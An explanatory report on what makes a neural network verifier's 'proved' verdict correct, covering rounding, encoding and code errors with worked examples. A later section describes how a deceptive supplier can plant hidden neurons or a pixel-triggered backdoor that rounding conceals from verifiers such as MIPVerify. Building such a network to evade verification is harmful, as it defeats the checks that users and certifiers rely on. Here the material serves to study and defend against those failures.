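# What it means for a neural network verification result to be correct: numerical, encoding and implementation soundness

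## What does a neural network verifier claim to prove?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in some region. Testing cannot show this because it covers only the inputs that somebody runs, and even a small region, such as all images that differ from a given one by a barely visible amount, contains more inputs than any computer could try. A neural network verifier is a program that attempts the proof automatically.

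Much of the interest in such proofs goes back to the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that imperceptible changes to an image could change the decision of even a very accurate network (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). Engineers also wanted guarantees for control systems. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near.

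Most verifiers come from university groups, and since 2020 their developers have compared them at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools and benchmarks from aviation, power grids, malware detection and robotics. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, because certification authorities will want evidence before they approve such software. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The properties to be verified for VGG16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

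### Networks and properties

For the purposes of a proof, a network is a function f that takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds this function from simple operations joined in a graph without loops. In a feed-forward ReLU network, the kind that most verifiers handle best, affine layers alternate with activation layers. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. An activation layer applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each number, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Both kinds of layer are piecewise linear, so the whole network is too. Its input space divides into pieces, and on each piece f is a linear formula.

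A very small network will serve as the example from here on. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2.

When x is positive, h1 equals x and h2 is zero. When x is negative, h1 is zero and h2 equals −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value |x|, and its output never exceeds 1. A person can see this at a glance, but a program must prove it using rules that would also work on a network with millions of neurons.

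A property has two parts, a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. It holds if, for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. For the small network, if P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q is y ≤ 1.5, there is no counterexample. If Q were y ≤ 0.9, x = 1 would be a counterexample.

Properties of real systems take the same form. One ACAS Xu property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. If the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60, then the network's score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500. (The network picks the action with the lowest score.) An expert in collision avoidance had to choose those numbers. Nobody can write down the full requirement for image recognition, because no formula defines what it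 is to recognise a cat, so researchers verify narrower conditions that a good classifier ought to meet.

The standard property to verify is local robustness. For an input x* and a small number ε, the precondition admits every x that differs from x* by at most ε in each coordinate, and the postcondition requires the network to give x the same class as x*. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so this requirement is a comparison of scores. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds a final affine layer that subtracts each score from the score of the class of x*. The property then becomes f(x) ≥ 0 throughout the region, where f is the extended network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, ε is 1/255, which is a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a verifier may prove robustness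 for a thousand test images without establishing anything about a new image outside those neighbourhoods.

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB query. The query usually describes a counterexample, so it contains the negation of the property. For the small network, the constraints would be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. If no x satisfies them, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds.

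### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. "Violated" normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Proved" usually comes with no evidence that can be checked so easily, so the user has to rely on the verifier. "Unknown" means the method was too coarse to decide or time ran out.

The field classifies verifiers by soundness and completeness. As Szász and colleagues define these terms, a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no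 counterexamples. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, works somewhat like this second program. It samples the network to look for the extremes of the output, and reports the property as proved if the extremes it finds don't violate it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

Claims of completeness also assume, often implicitly, that the verifier has enough time to finish. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the verifier PyRAT say that for ReLU networks it will give a true or false result "given enough time". In practice, verifiers often run out of time. For one 2026 benchmark, Kaulen ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. On the worst of the six networks,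 14.33% timed out.

In both definitions, a property is true if it holds for f as a function on the real numbers. A verdict can also be correct in other senses.

### How verifiers reach a verdict

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the methods by the ideas they use: reachability analysis, optimisation and search. Current tools combine all three, but each is easier to understand separately.

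**Interval propagation** is the fastest and crudest method. It replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper bound and computes new bounds layer by layer. In an affine layer, multiplying by a positive weight keeps the two bounds in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied to each bound directly. In the small network, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. The resulting bound, y ≤ 2, is correct but does not establish y ≤ 1.5, so the verdict is unknown. The bound is loose because h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h2 reaches 1 only at x = −1. The intervals do not capture this dependence, so the calculation allows both to equal 1 at once.

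**Linear relaxation** keeps some of the dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU does nothing, and if u is at most zero, the output is zero. Only a ReLU whose input can take either sign needs an approximation. For such an "unstable" neuron, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual pair of bounds:

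αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. The true graph lies between the two lines, so anything that holds for every point between them holds for the network. In the small network l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, which gives

h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and h2 ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

Adding these cancels the terms in x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the property y ≤ 1.5, and the bound y ≤ 1 is exact here.

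The lower bound depends on the choice of α. If both neurons use the same slope, the terms cancel again and y ≥ 0, the best possible bound. With slope 1 for h1 and slope 0 for h2, the result is only y ≥ x, so y ≥ −1. All of these bounds are safe, but a poor choice of α can make the bound too loose to prove the property. The best-known methods of this type, DeepPoly and CROWN, express the bounds of later layers in terms of earlier ones until only the input remains. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, lets each neuron have its own lines and extends the idea to curved activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. α-CROWN, a later method, tunes the slopes by gradient descent. PyRAT and several other tools instead use zonotopes, which enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram. On the small network, a zonotope also gives an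 output between 0 and 1.

**Exact encodings** translate the network into constraints without approximation and hand these to a general-purpose solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) accepts logical conditions mixed with arithmetic, so each ReLU becomes two implications: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0. The solver then looks for a solution of the negated query. For the small network, it would try x > 0, where y = x, and find that y > 1.5 contradicts x ≤ 1. The case x ≤ 0 likewise contradicts x ≥ −1, so the negated query is unsatisfiable. Reluplex and its successor Marabou belong to this family.

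Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For h1 the constraints are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ a and h1 ≤ x + 1 − a. Setting a = 1 forces h1 = x, and setting a = 0 forces h1 = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest h1 that the constraints allow is 0.5x + 0.5, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. The exact problem is therefore hard only because of the either-or choices, one per unstable neuron. It is NP-complete, meaning that every known algorithm can need time exponential in the number of those choices. Solvers also work within small numerical tolerances, so a mathematically exact encoding may not give an exact answer.

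**Branch and bound** combines quickly computed bounds with case distinctions. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If these don't settle the property, it divides the problem and tries again on each part. It can divide the input region, or it can pick one unstable ReLU and treat the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the second form, in which a heuristic chooses the neuron to split. Within each case the chosen ReLU is linear, so its approximation error disappears. On the small network, dividing the input region once at x = 0 lets even interval propagation prove the property. For x in [0, 1], h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 is zero, so y ≤ 1. For x in [−1, 0], h1 is zero and h2 lies in [0, 1], so again y ≤ 1. Since both parts satisfy the property, the whole region does too.

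Branch and bound can be complete because splitting every unstable neuron would leave only linear problems, which a solver can decide exactly. But each split may double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ cases are too many to check, so the method depends on bounds tight enough to close most branches early.

This combination now dominates the field. Tools based on bound propagation have won every recent VNN-COMP, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors. It proved the property in 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 instances and found counterexamples in another 1,182. Ladner and colleagues also report on SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching.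 It found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so its lack of branching does not account for the whole gap. Still, finding violations now seems easier than proving properties.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Everything so far has assumed exact real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have the form s × 2ᵉ, where the significand s holds the leading digits and the exponent e sets the scale. The two common formats are single precision (binary32), which stores 23 bits of significand and 8 of exponent, and double precision (binary64), which stores 52 and 11. Each also stores a sign bit. Normal numbers have a leading 1 that is not stored, so their precision is 24 and 53 bits respectively.

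Only finitely many numbers fit such a format, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, binary64 contains only the even integers. When the exact result of an operation falls between two numbers in the format, the computer has to round it. Usually it rounds to the nearest one, and in a tie it picks the one whose last bit is zero. With this rule, the relative error of one operation in the normal range is at most 2⁻⁵³ in binary64, about one part in 10¹⁶, and 2⁻²⁴ in binary32, about one part in 17 million. A computer can also round every result down, towards −∞, or up, towards +∞.

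These errors are tiny, but they mean that floating-point addition, unlike addition of real numbers, is not associative, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. In binary64, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two neighbouring numbers in the format and the tie rounds to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the first two terms cancel and the answer is 1. Szász and colleagues give this example with rounding towards −∞, which produces the same two results. They also show that the result can depend on the format, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64.

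When the small network runs, its final sum happens to need no rounding, because one of its two hidden values is always zero. A single neuron in a larger network may add thousands of products, with rounding, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. Verifiers also compute their bounds in floating point; α,β-CROWN, for example, uses 32-bit or 64-bit precision. Both the 1 in a bound such as y ≤ 1 and the y that a running network produces may therefore be rounded.

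## In what different senses can a verification result be correct?

Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the running network are separate sources of error, and there are others. A verification starts with a requirement that someone has in mind. An engineer writes the requirement as a query and exports the trained network to a file. The verifier reads the file as a mathematical function and uses a method to bound that function. The verifier's code carries out the method in finite precision and reports "proved" if the bound is tight enough. But the requirement is about the network as it later runs, in a separate program and often on other hardware.

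Calling a verifier "sound" means little without specifying what its verdicts are true of. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, which deals with ordinary programs, bases soundness on a semantics, a mathematical description that should include every behaviour of the real system. If the semantics treats floating-point variables as real numbers, an analysis can be sound for that semantics and still be wrong about the program.

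### From the verdict back to the requirement

Let f be the trained network as a function on real numbers, and let f* be the function the exported file describes. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish them because they can differ. The requirement has a precondition P₀ and a postcondition Q₀, while the query has P and Q. Let A be the verification method in exact arithmetic, and A′ the same method in finite precision. X is the set of inputs the deployed program can receive, and r(x) is the set of outputs it can return for input x. Szász and colleagues define r(x) as a set because the order of additions may vary from run to run. On a deterministic machine, r(x) has one member.

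A "proved" verdict establishes the requirement if five implications hold (∀ means "for every"):

- Code: the verifier reports "proved" ⇒ A′ proves (P, Q)
- Rounding: A′ proves (P, Q) ⇒ A proves (P, Q)
- Method: A proves (P, Q) ⇒ ∀x: if P(x) then Q(f*(x))
- Encoding: ∀x: if P(x) then Q(f*(x)) ⇒ ∀x: if P₀(x) then Q₀(f(x))
- Execution: ∀x: if P₀(x) then Q₀(f(x)) ⇒ ∀x in X, ∀z in r(x): if P₀(x) then Q₀(z)

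Each link rests on its own assumption, and each can break on the small network that computes |x|.

**Implementation soundness** means that no bug in the code changes the verdict. Suppose the code for interval propagation forgets to swap the bounds when a weight is negative. For x in [−1, 1], it then gives −x a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of −1, and computes the interval [1, 1] for y. It therefore "proves" y ≥ 0.5, which is false because y = 0 at x = 0.

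**Numerical soundness** means that rounding never yields a tighter bound than exact arithmetic would justify. Suppose the query allows x to range from −1 to 1.0000000001 and the property is y ≤ 1. A verifier that stores the upper limit in binary32 rounds it to 1. Linear relaxation then gives y ≤ 1, but the largest allowed input is a counterexample. Outward rounding would have moved the limit up to the next binary32 number, and the proof would have correctly failed.

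**Algorithmic soundness** covers the method link and assumes that the mathematics is right. A method that evaluates the network at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and takes the largest result as an upper bound gets 0.5. Even with perfect code and exact arithmetic, it would therefore "prove" y ≤ 0.9, although y = 1 at x = 1.

**Encoding soundness** concerns the encoding link. It requires that f* and f agree on the inputs in question, that every input satisfying P₀ also satisfies P, and that Q is at least as strict as Q₀. Suppose the surrounding program divides an angle in degrees by 90 before it calls the network, and the requirement is y ≤ 1.5 for all angles from −180 to 180. A query with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 covers only half of these angles and misses 180 degrees, where x = 2 and y = 2 violates the requirement. The file can also be wrong. If the export loses the neuron h2, the file describes ReLU(x), and a verifier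 can correctly prove y ≤ 0 for x between −1 and 0, even though the trained network returns 1 at x = −1.

A query can safely cover more inputs than the requirement does. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that means "yes" or "no", which the network receives as 0 or 1. Queries usually admit every number in between, because restricting each such input to 0 or 1 makes verification much slower. A proof for the whole interval also holds for 0 and 1. But the verifier may report a counterexample such as 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

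**Practical soundness** concerns the deployed program. A verifier has it if "proved" implies that, for every x in X that satisfies P, every z in r(x) satisfies Q. Most verifiers reason about the real-valued function, so they also need the execution link. That link holds if every output of the program lies within δ of f(x) and the proof leaves a margin of at least δ. On the small network, the bound y ≤ 1 leaves a margin of 0.5 for the property y ≤ 1.5 and no margin for the property y ≤ 1. The link can fail if the program converts a binary64 input to binary32. The function f satisfies the property "if |x| ≤ 0.9999999999, then y ≤ 0.9999999999", but the program rounds the largest of these inputs to 1 and returns 1, violating the property.

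Common activation functions show the same effect. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in real arithmetic. In binary32 it can decrease, returning 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing is therefore correct for f but wrong for the program.

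Each example breaks one link and leaves the other four intact, so no link follows from the rest. A verdict can also be false about f but true about r. The verifier that rounded 1.0000000001 to 1 gave a false proof about f, but a program that converts its inputs to binary32 does return at most 1 on the whole region. Szász and colleagues note a similar case in classifiers, where a slightly negative difference between two scores can round to zero, so the deployed network passes a test that f fails. The angle query holds for both f and r but is not what the engineer meant.

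### One certifier, several broken links

These failures also occur together in real tools. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a published robustness certifier, a verifier that checks a network's outputs one at a time with a quick calculation based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning score leads by more than the constant times ε, no input change of size ε can alter the class.

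The certifier estimated its constants by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. A constant that is too small makes a network look more robust than it is, so the method was unsound even before any errors in code or rounding. The code also had bugs, one of which certified any output whose scores were all equal. For networks with very small weights, rounding turned the constant into 0, which implies that the output never changes.

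Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier with a sound method and exact rational arithmetic, and proved its code correct. This addressed errors in the certifier's method, rounding and code, but not errors from running the network itself, as they noted. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) then found that the certifier issued false certificates because the networks run in floating point.

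| Sense | Object | Typical failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic soundness | The method in exact arithmetic | A bound estimated from samples or from below | A mathematical proof of the method |
| Numerical soundness | The verifier's arithmetic | A bound that rounds inward | Outward rounding or exact rational arithmetic |
| Encoding soundness | The network file and the query | A wrong input range, or an export that changes the function | Generating the query from the requirement; comparing the file with the original network |
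| Implementation soundness | The verifier's code | A bug that tightens a bound | A proof of the code, or a certificate that a simpler program rechecks |
| Practical soundness | The deployed program | Rounding, or another order of additions, pushes an output past the limit | A bound on the program's rounding error in a stated deployment environment |

### How the literature names these senses

The word "implementation" causes the most confusion. When Tobler and colleagues verify a certifier "at the implementation level", they mean the certifier's own code, whereas Manino and colleagues mean the C code that runs the network. In this report, "implementation" always means the verifier's code, and "deployed program" means the code that runs the network.

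Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds f correctly even though it computes in floating point, so the term combines algorithmic and numerical soundness and assumes the code is correct. Their practical soundness is the one defined above. They stress that using exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not provide practical soundness, because the verifier would still bound f and not r.

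They also say that Cordeiro and colleagues have observed the same problem under the name "implementation gap". The two overlap, but the implementation gap is wider. It includes the export to ONNX, which is still largely manual and unverified, as well as number formats and runs that nobody can reproduce exactly. It therefore covers the file's half of encoding soundness as well as the execution link. Cordeiro and colleagues also include randomness in training, which matters to anyone who retrains a verified network but breaks no link if the deployed weights are the ones that were verified.

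The other half of encoding soundness, the query, corresponds to the "embedding gap". The term goes back to *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a specification language for programs that contain neural networks. Cordeiro and colleagues put it in symbols. A function e turns the objects of the problem into vectors, the network f processes them, and a function u turns the result back. A program s then uses the combination u∘f∘e. To prove a property Ψ of the whole program, one needs three statements:

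Ξ(f)

∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e)

∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

A neural network verifier proves only Ξ(f), a property of vectors. In the angle example, e is division by 90, and the query was wrong because the engineer overlooked this division. The last statement goes beyond the chain above, since even a correct property of the network may not make the whole system safe.

Murray's "semantic gap" is narrower than the implementation gap. It is the difference between the real arithmetic that a tool assumes and the floating-point arithmetic in which the network runs, so it belongs to the execution link alone. Murray's theory also assumes that every operation rounds to nearest in the standard way, which excludes, for example, hardware that fuses several operations into one. Szász and colleagues' deployment environment includes all such details. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness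 of the Partitioning Engine*, use "semantic gap" differently. They proved properties of an exact real-arithmetic model of their verifier, and their gap is the difference between that model and the verifier's Python code, so it concerns the code and rounding links.

These differences in scope explain only some of the disagreements in the literature. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which introduced the verifier GPUPoly, defines a "floating point sound" analysis as one that contains all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of operations. This comes close to practical soundness. Murray accordingly lists DeepPoly, the method behind GPUPoly, as sound for floating-point execution, whereas Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary. They disagree partly because Murray fixes the number format and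 Szász and colleagues do not. But the two accounts also conflict on the order of additions. Murray takes the claim about all orders "as given" from GPUPoly's developers, while Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed in one order can miss the result of another, so their account is better supported.

The two papers also disagree about whether α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, has numerical soundness. Szász and colleagues count it among the tools that bound f correctly despite rounding, but Murray lists it among those that assume real arithmetic even in their own computation.

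### Honest and deceptive suppliers

How much an unsound step in verification matters depends on who made the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) distinguishes two threat models. In the first, an honest supplier provides a fixed network, and an adversary can choose only its inputs. In the second, the adversary also chooses the weights and architecture. The second model is realistic whenever someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

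With an honestly trained network, the adversary has to look for inputs where the verifier's proof only just succeeds. Jia and Rinard found such cases by changing the brightness of ordinary images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images, where rounding had made the certified region slightly too large. For three honestly trained image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that refuted certificates from the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of ε for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among images with ordinary pixel values found no false certificates.

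A deceptive supplier can make rounding errors large on purpose. The supplier only has to add one hidden neuron to the small network, h3, which always equals 2²⁴, and change the output to y = h1 + h2 + h3 − 2²⁴. In real arithmetic the new terms cancel, and f is still |x|. In binary32, adding from left to right, the program rounds away |x| when it adds 2²⁴, so it returns 0 for every x between −1 and 1. A verifier that analyzes f will correctly prove y ≥ 0.5 for x between 0.5 and 1, but the program will violate this property at every input in that region.

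Murray did much the same to the real classifiers by adding a constant of a million or more to each neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. At ε = 0.3, the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples to 24 of them. For a network that classifies photographs of objects, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Szász and colleagues hide a backdoor that the deployment environment switches on.

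Measurements of how far the program deviates from f are useful evidence if nobody has arranged for the unmeasured cases to be worse. They are much weaker evidence for a network built to deceive, where only a bound that accounts for the network's actual weights is sufficient. The certifier in Murray's experiment could not distinguish the two kinds of network because their Lipschitz constants were the same.

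Deceptive suppliers can also exploit bugs. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which triggered a bug in the older certifier. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Training the network oneself may not prevent this, since an adversary who chooses only the initial weights can trigger the same bug even after training for robustness.

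## How can rounding inside the verifier produce a false proof?

A single rounded addition can make a verifier prove a false property. Suppose a network's output is y = (−2²⁴ − 1) + 2²⁴ + 0.5 for every input in some region. The exact value is −0.5, so the property y ≥ 0 is false. A verifier that works in binary32 first computes −2²⁴ − 1. The format contains only even integers just beyond 2²⁴, so this result is a tie and rounds to −2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴ gives 0, and adding 0.5 gives 0.5. The verifier takes 0.5 as a lower bound on y and reports the property as proved.

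Outward rounding prevents this. The verifier computes the sum twice, once rounding every step down and once rounding every step up. The successive results are −2²⁴ − 2, −2 and −1.5 when rounding down, and −2²⁴, 0 and 0.5 when rounding up. The resulting interval, [−1.5, 0.5], contains the exact value but also negative numbers, so the verdict becomes "unknown". The wider interval also prevents the verifier from proving the true property y ≥ −1.

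The verdict "y ≥ 0" is false of f, however the network itself rounds when it runs.

### Bounds computed layer by layer

For each neuron, interval propagation multiplies bounds by weights, then adds up the products and the constant. Each operation may round, and rounding to nearest can move a bound in either direction. Classical error analysis, which Murray also uses, shows that the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the products' absolute values. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ in binary32 and 2⁻⁵³ in binary64, and the formula does not cover numbers too small for the normal range. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard handwritten-digit image, the factor is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in binary32 and 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in binary64.

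The actual error is usually much smaller, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It causes a false proof only if it exceeds the margin by which the bound satisfies the property, so a proof with a large margin is probably right even if the verifier ignores rounding. But branch and bound stops dividing a branch as soon as its bound satisfies the property, so some branches may have very small margins. The error can also be large when big terms cancel, as in the sum above, where terms of about 17 million leave a result of −0.5.

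Rounding also affects the lines that linear relaxation uses to enclose each ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −3 and 7. The upper line should have slope 7/10 and pass through the points (−3, 0) and (7, 7). In binary32, the slope 0.7 rounds down to about 0.69999999, and the constant term, 2.1, also rounds down. The line then reaches only about 6.9999998 at z = 7, where the ReLU returns 7, so it excludes a value that the network takes. A safe verifier rounds both the slope and the constant term up, which keeps the line on or above the ReLU at both ends and therefore everywhere between them.

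Later steps multiply these slopes by weights to express a bound in terms of the network's inputs, and each multiplication rounds again. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers also merge layers whose ReLUs are always active. The merged weights are rounded products too.

Even a linear classifier, which needs no relaxation, can get a false certificate. Its exact robustness radius at an input x is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the distance to the decision boundary. If a computer rounds this quotient up, the certified region extends slightly past the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes a search for adversarial examples in that extra space. The weaker of its two tests counts an example if the computed length of the change is within the certified radius, so rounding in that length can help the attack. The stricter test requires the true length to be within the radius. The search succeeded less often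 under the stricter test, but each success there shows that a certificate was false.

### Solvers and their tolerances

Verifiers based on exact encodings pass their constraints to a solver for linear or mixed-integer programs. Most such solvers use binary64 and accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. A feasibility tolerance sets how far a solution may violate a constraint, and an integrality tolerance sets how far an integer variable's value may be from an integer. In Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, these tolerances default to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ respectively.

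These tolerances seem negligible, but a large constant can magnify them. The mixed-integer encoding of h1 = ReLU(x) in the small network used the exact bounds −1 and 1. If a verifier has no good bounds, it can use some large number M instead:

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ Ma, h1 ≤ x + M(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Let M = 10⁶ and x = −1. With a = 0, the constraints correctly force h1 = 0. But the solver also accepts a = 10⁻⁶ as an integer, which makes the third constraint h1 ≤ 1, so the solver may set h1 = 1. Since h2 is correctly 1 at x = −1, the solver then gets y = 2 and returns this as a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5. With M = 2, the same error in a would let h1 rise only to 0.000002.

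Running the network at x = −1 shows that this is a false alarm, because the true output is 1. Loosened constraints tend to cause false alarms. Every real behaviour of the network still satisfies the loosened constraints, so if they have no solution, the property holds. A false proof requires the computation to rule out something the network really does.

A verifier can produce a false proof if it rounds a bound the wrong way and so excludes values a neuron can reach. For example, if a neuron's output h can reach 1.0000001 but the verifier rounds the upper bound to 1 and uses it as M, the constraint h ≤ Ma excludes the values above 1. If the verifier wrongly rounds the upper bound on a ReLU's input to 0, it may fix the output at zero and remove the neuron from the problem.

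The solver can also wrongly report that the constraints are infeasible (have no solution). In binary64, the opening example works with 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴. The negated query requires y < 0, but the solver computes y = 0.5 and wrongly finds a contradiction. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes Sherlock, a tool whose guarantee depends directly on the solver's report of infeasibility. Sherlock finds a high output by local search, adds a small amount δ and uses Gurobi to check whether any input in the region reaches the new value. If Gurobi reports infeasibility, Sherlock returns that value as an upper bound.

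Tolerances can also cause false proofs when a verifier relies on a solver's optimal value. To prove y ≥ 0, for example, a verifier may use a solver to minimize y. If the solver stops slightly early, it returns a value that is too high. A question on Gurobi's support forum, *Does the Gurobi MIP Solver use safe bounds?*, describes this for a packing problem. The solver disregarded improvements smaller than 10⁻⁹ per unit, and the "optimal" value could exceed the true minimum by a small multiple of 10⁻⁸.

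Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, for instance proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, does not guarantee a correct result. The size of the rounding error depends on the network, and no fixed allowance covers every network.

### A network built to fool the solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed how large the error can become. Their main target was MIPVerify, a verifier that uses the mixed-integer encoding and was then among the best complete verifiers. Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1 and three important neurons:

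A = ReLU(x − 0.5), B = ReLU(σA + 1), C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1).

The number σ is below −2, and ω is enormous. For x up to 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1. Once x is noticeably above 0.5, ωB is far below ω and C is 0. The network assigns one class if C = 1 and another if C = 0, so the two halves of the input range belong to different classes.

If ω is above 2⁵³, the value of C depends on the order of addition. In binary64, ω − ω + 1 gives 1, but ω + 1 − ω gives 0. Zombori and colleagues assumed that the running network adds the constant 1 last and so gets the right answer. A commercial solver rearranges its constraints by rules that users cannot see, so it can add the 1 earlier and lose it to rounding.

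They used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 is classified differently from x = 0.75. They tested all 8,500 combinations of 500 values of σ and 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Half of the range is classified differently, but none of the solvers found a counterexample for any combination.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious on inspection, so Zombori and colleagues replaced it with a product of smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers, which average about 6.5 or 2.1 respectively. MIPVerify falsely verified all of these networks when ω was above 2⁵⁴. When ω was exactly 2⁵⁴, it falsely verified between 92% and 99% of them with all three solvers, depending on σ and the number of layers.

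They then used the construction as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained for robustness. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset, and raising it above 0.05 is within the tested ε of 0.1, so every image has a counterexample. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported counterexamples or misclassifications for 4.38% of the test images, the same share as for the original network.

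Zombori and colleagues also ran short, untuned tests of other verifiers:

| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| ReluVal | Found the counterexample in the simple network; could not process the digit classifier |
| Neurify | Wrongly reported all 1,000 tested digit images as safe |
| nnenum | Wrongly reported 180 of 980 as safe, and the rest as unknown |
| RefinePoly | Wrongly reported 33 of 980 as safe, and failed to decide the rest |

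ReluVal rounds its intervals outward, but by a fixed constant regardless of the size of the numbers, and it computes the coefficients of its linear bounds in ordinary floating point. Zombori and colleagues therefore expected that an attack designed for ReluVal could succeed. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, which accounts for rounding error in its bounds, with a mixed-integer solver. Its 33 errors suggest that safe bounds are not enough if the final result comes from an ordinary solver.

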